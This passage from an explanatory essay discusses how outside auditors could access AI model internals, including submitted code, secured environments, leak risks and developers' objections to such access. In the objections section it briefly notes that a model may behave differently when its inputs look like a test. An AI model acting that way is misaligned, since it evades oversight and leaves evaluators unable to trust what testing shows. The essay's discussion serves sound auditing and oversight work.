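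The drawback is that researchers can't explore freely. Interpretability work often begins with examining data without a precise question, and unfamiliar code rarely works the first time. Casper and colleagues describe a partial remedy, in which auditors develop their code on a mock version of the model that they can access fully, then submit it to run on the real one. An open-weight model could serve the same purpose. Testing code this way catches programming errors, but auditors can't learn from a mock model what is unusual about the real one.

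One proposal is to let vetted researchers examine raw activations in a secured environment, either at the developer's offices or on machines it controls, so they can follow up on what they find. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries visit nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything a visitor does and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices.

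These precautions can stop researchers from taking away 1.3 GB of activations, but not from remembering that the model has 80 layers or how the developer trained it. Legal agreements have to cover what researchers remember, and these can also restrict what they publish. The developer may also prefer to give access to researchers who are unlikely to criticize it. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research should decide who gets access.

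For most outside research, submitted code looks like the best choice. It allows causal experiments on the real model, and the developer can calculate its maximum risk to the weights in advance. Secured environments make more sense for the few evaluators who audit a model before release and need to explore it quickly. Text descriptions would be most useful within either arrangement, where researchers could test a description against the activation it came from. Fixed scores are easy enough to offer in addition, but they aren't a substitute.

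### Developers' objections

Some developers argue that auditors don't need to look inside a system. In 2021, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google told legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was discussing source code, which reveals little about what a trained model has learned, so its argument is stronger for source code than for activations. Input and output testing can also easily miss that a model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test.

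The objection about leaks is well founded for raw activations from many layers, which would probably help someone copy a model more than anything current APIs return. It is much weaker if evaluators receive only a few numbers per experiment. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be a greater leak risk than its auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. But Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Conflict-of-interest rules like those for financial auditors would reduce that risk.

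Outside access also takes up staff time, often just before a release, when the company has least to spare. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, which would shorten negotiations, and one employee to coordinate each evaluation. Bucknall and Trager expect that strong security could slow down a commercial API, so they suggest running a separate service for research. This would spare customers the slowdown, but the company would have to pay for extra machines and maintenance.

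Developers may also worry about their reputation if evaluators publish alarming findings. The harm to the company is real, but it is a poor reason to refuse access, since evaluations are meant to find such problems. This worry also helps explain why Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to provide it. Shevlane suggested that governments could require developers to allow a minimum level of interpretability testing by outsiders. Casper and colleagues would let a developer challenge a particular request and have someone else settle the dispute. The developer would then have to explain what a specific experiment could leak, which is much harder for a 640-byte result than for activations in general.
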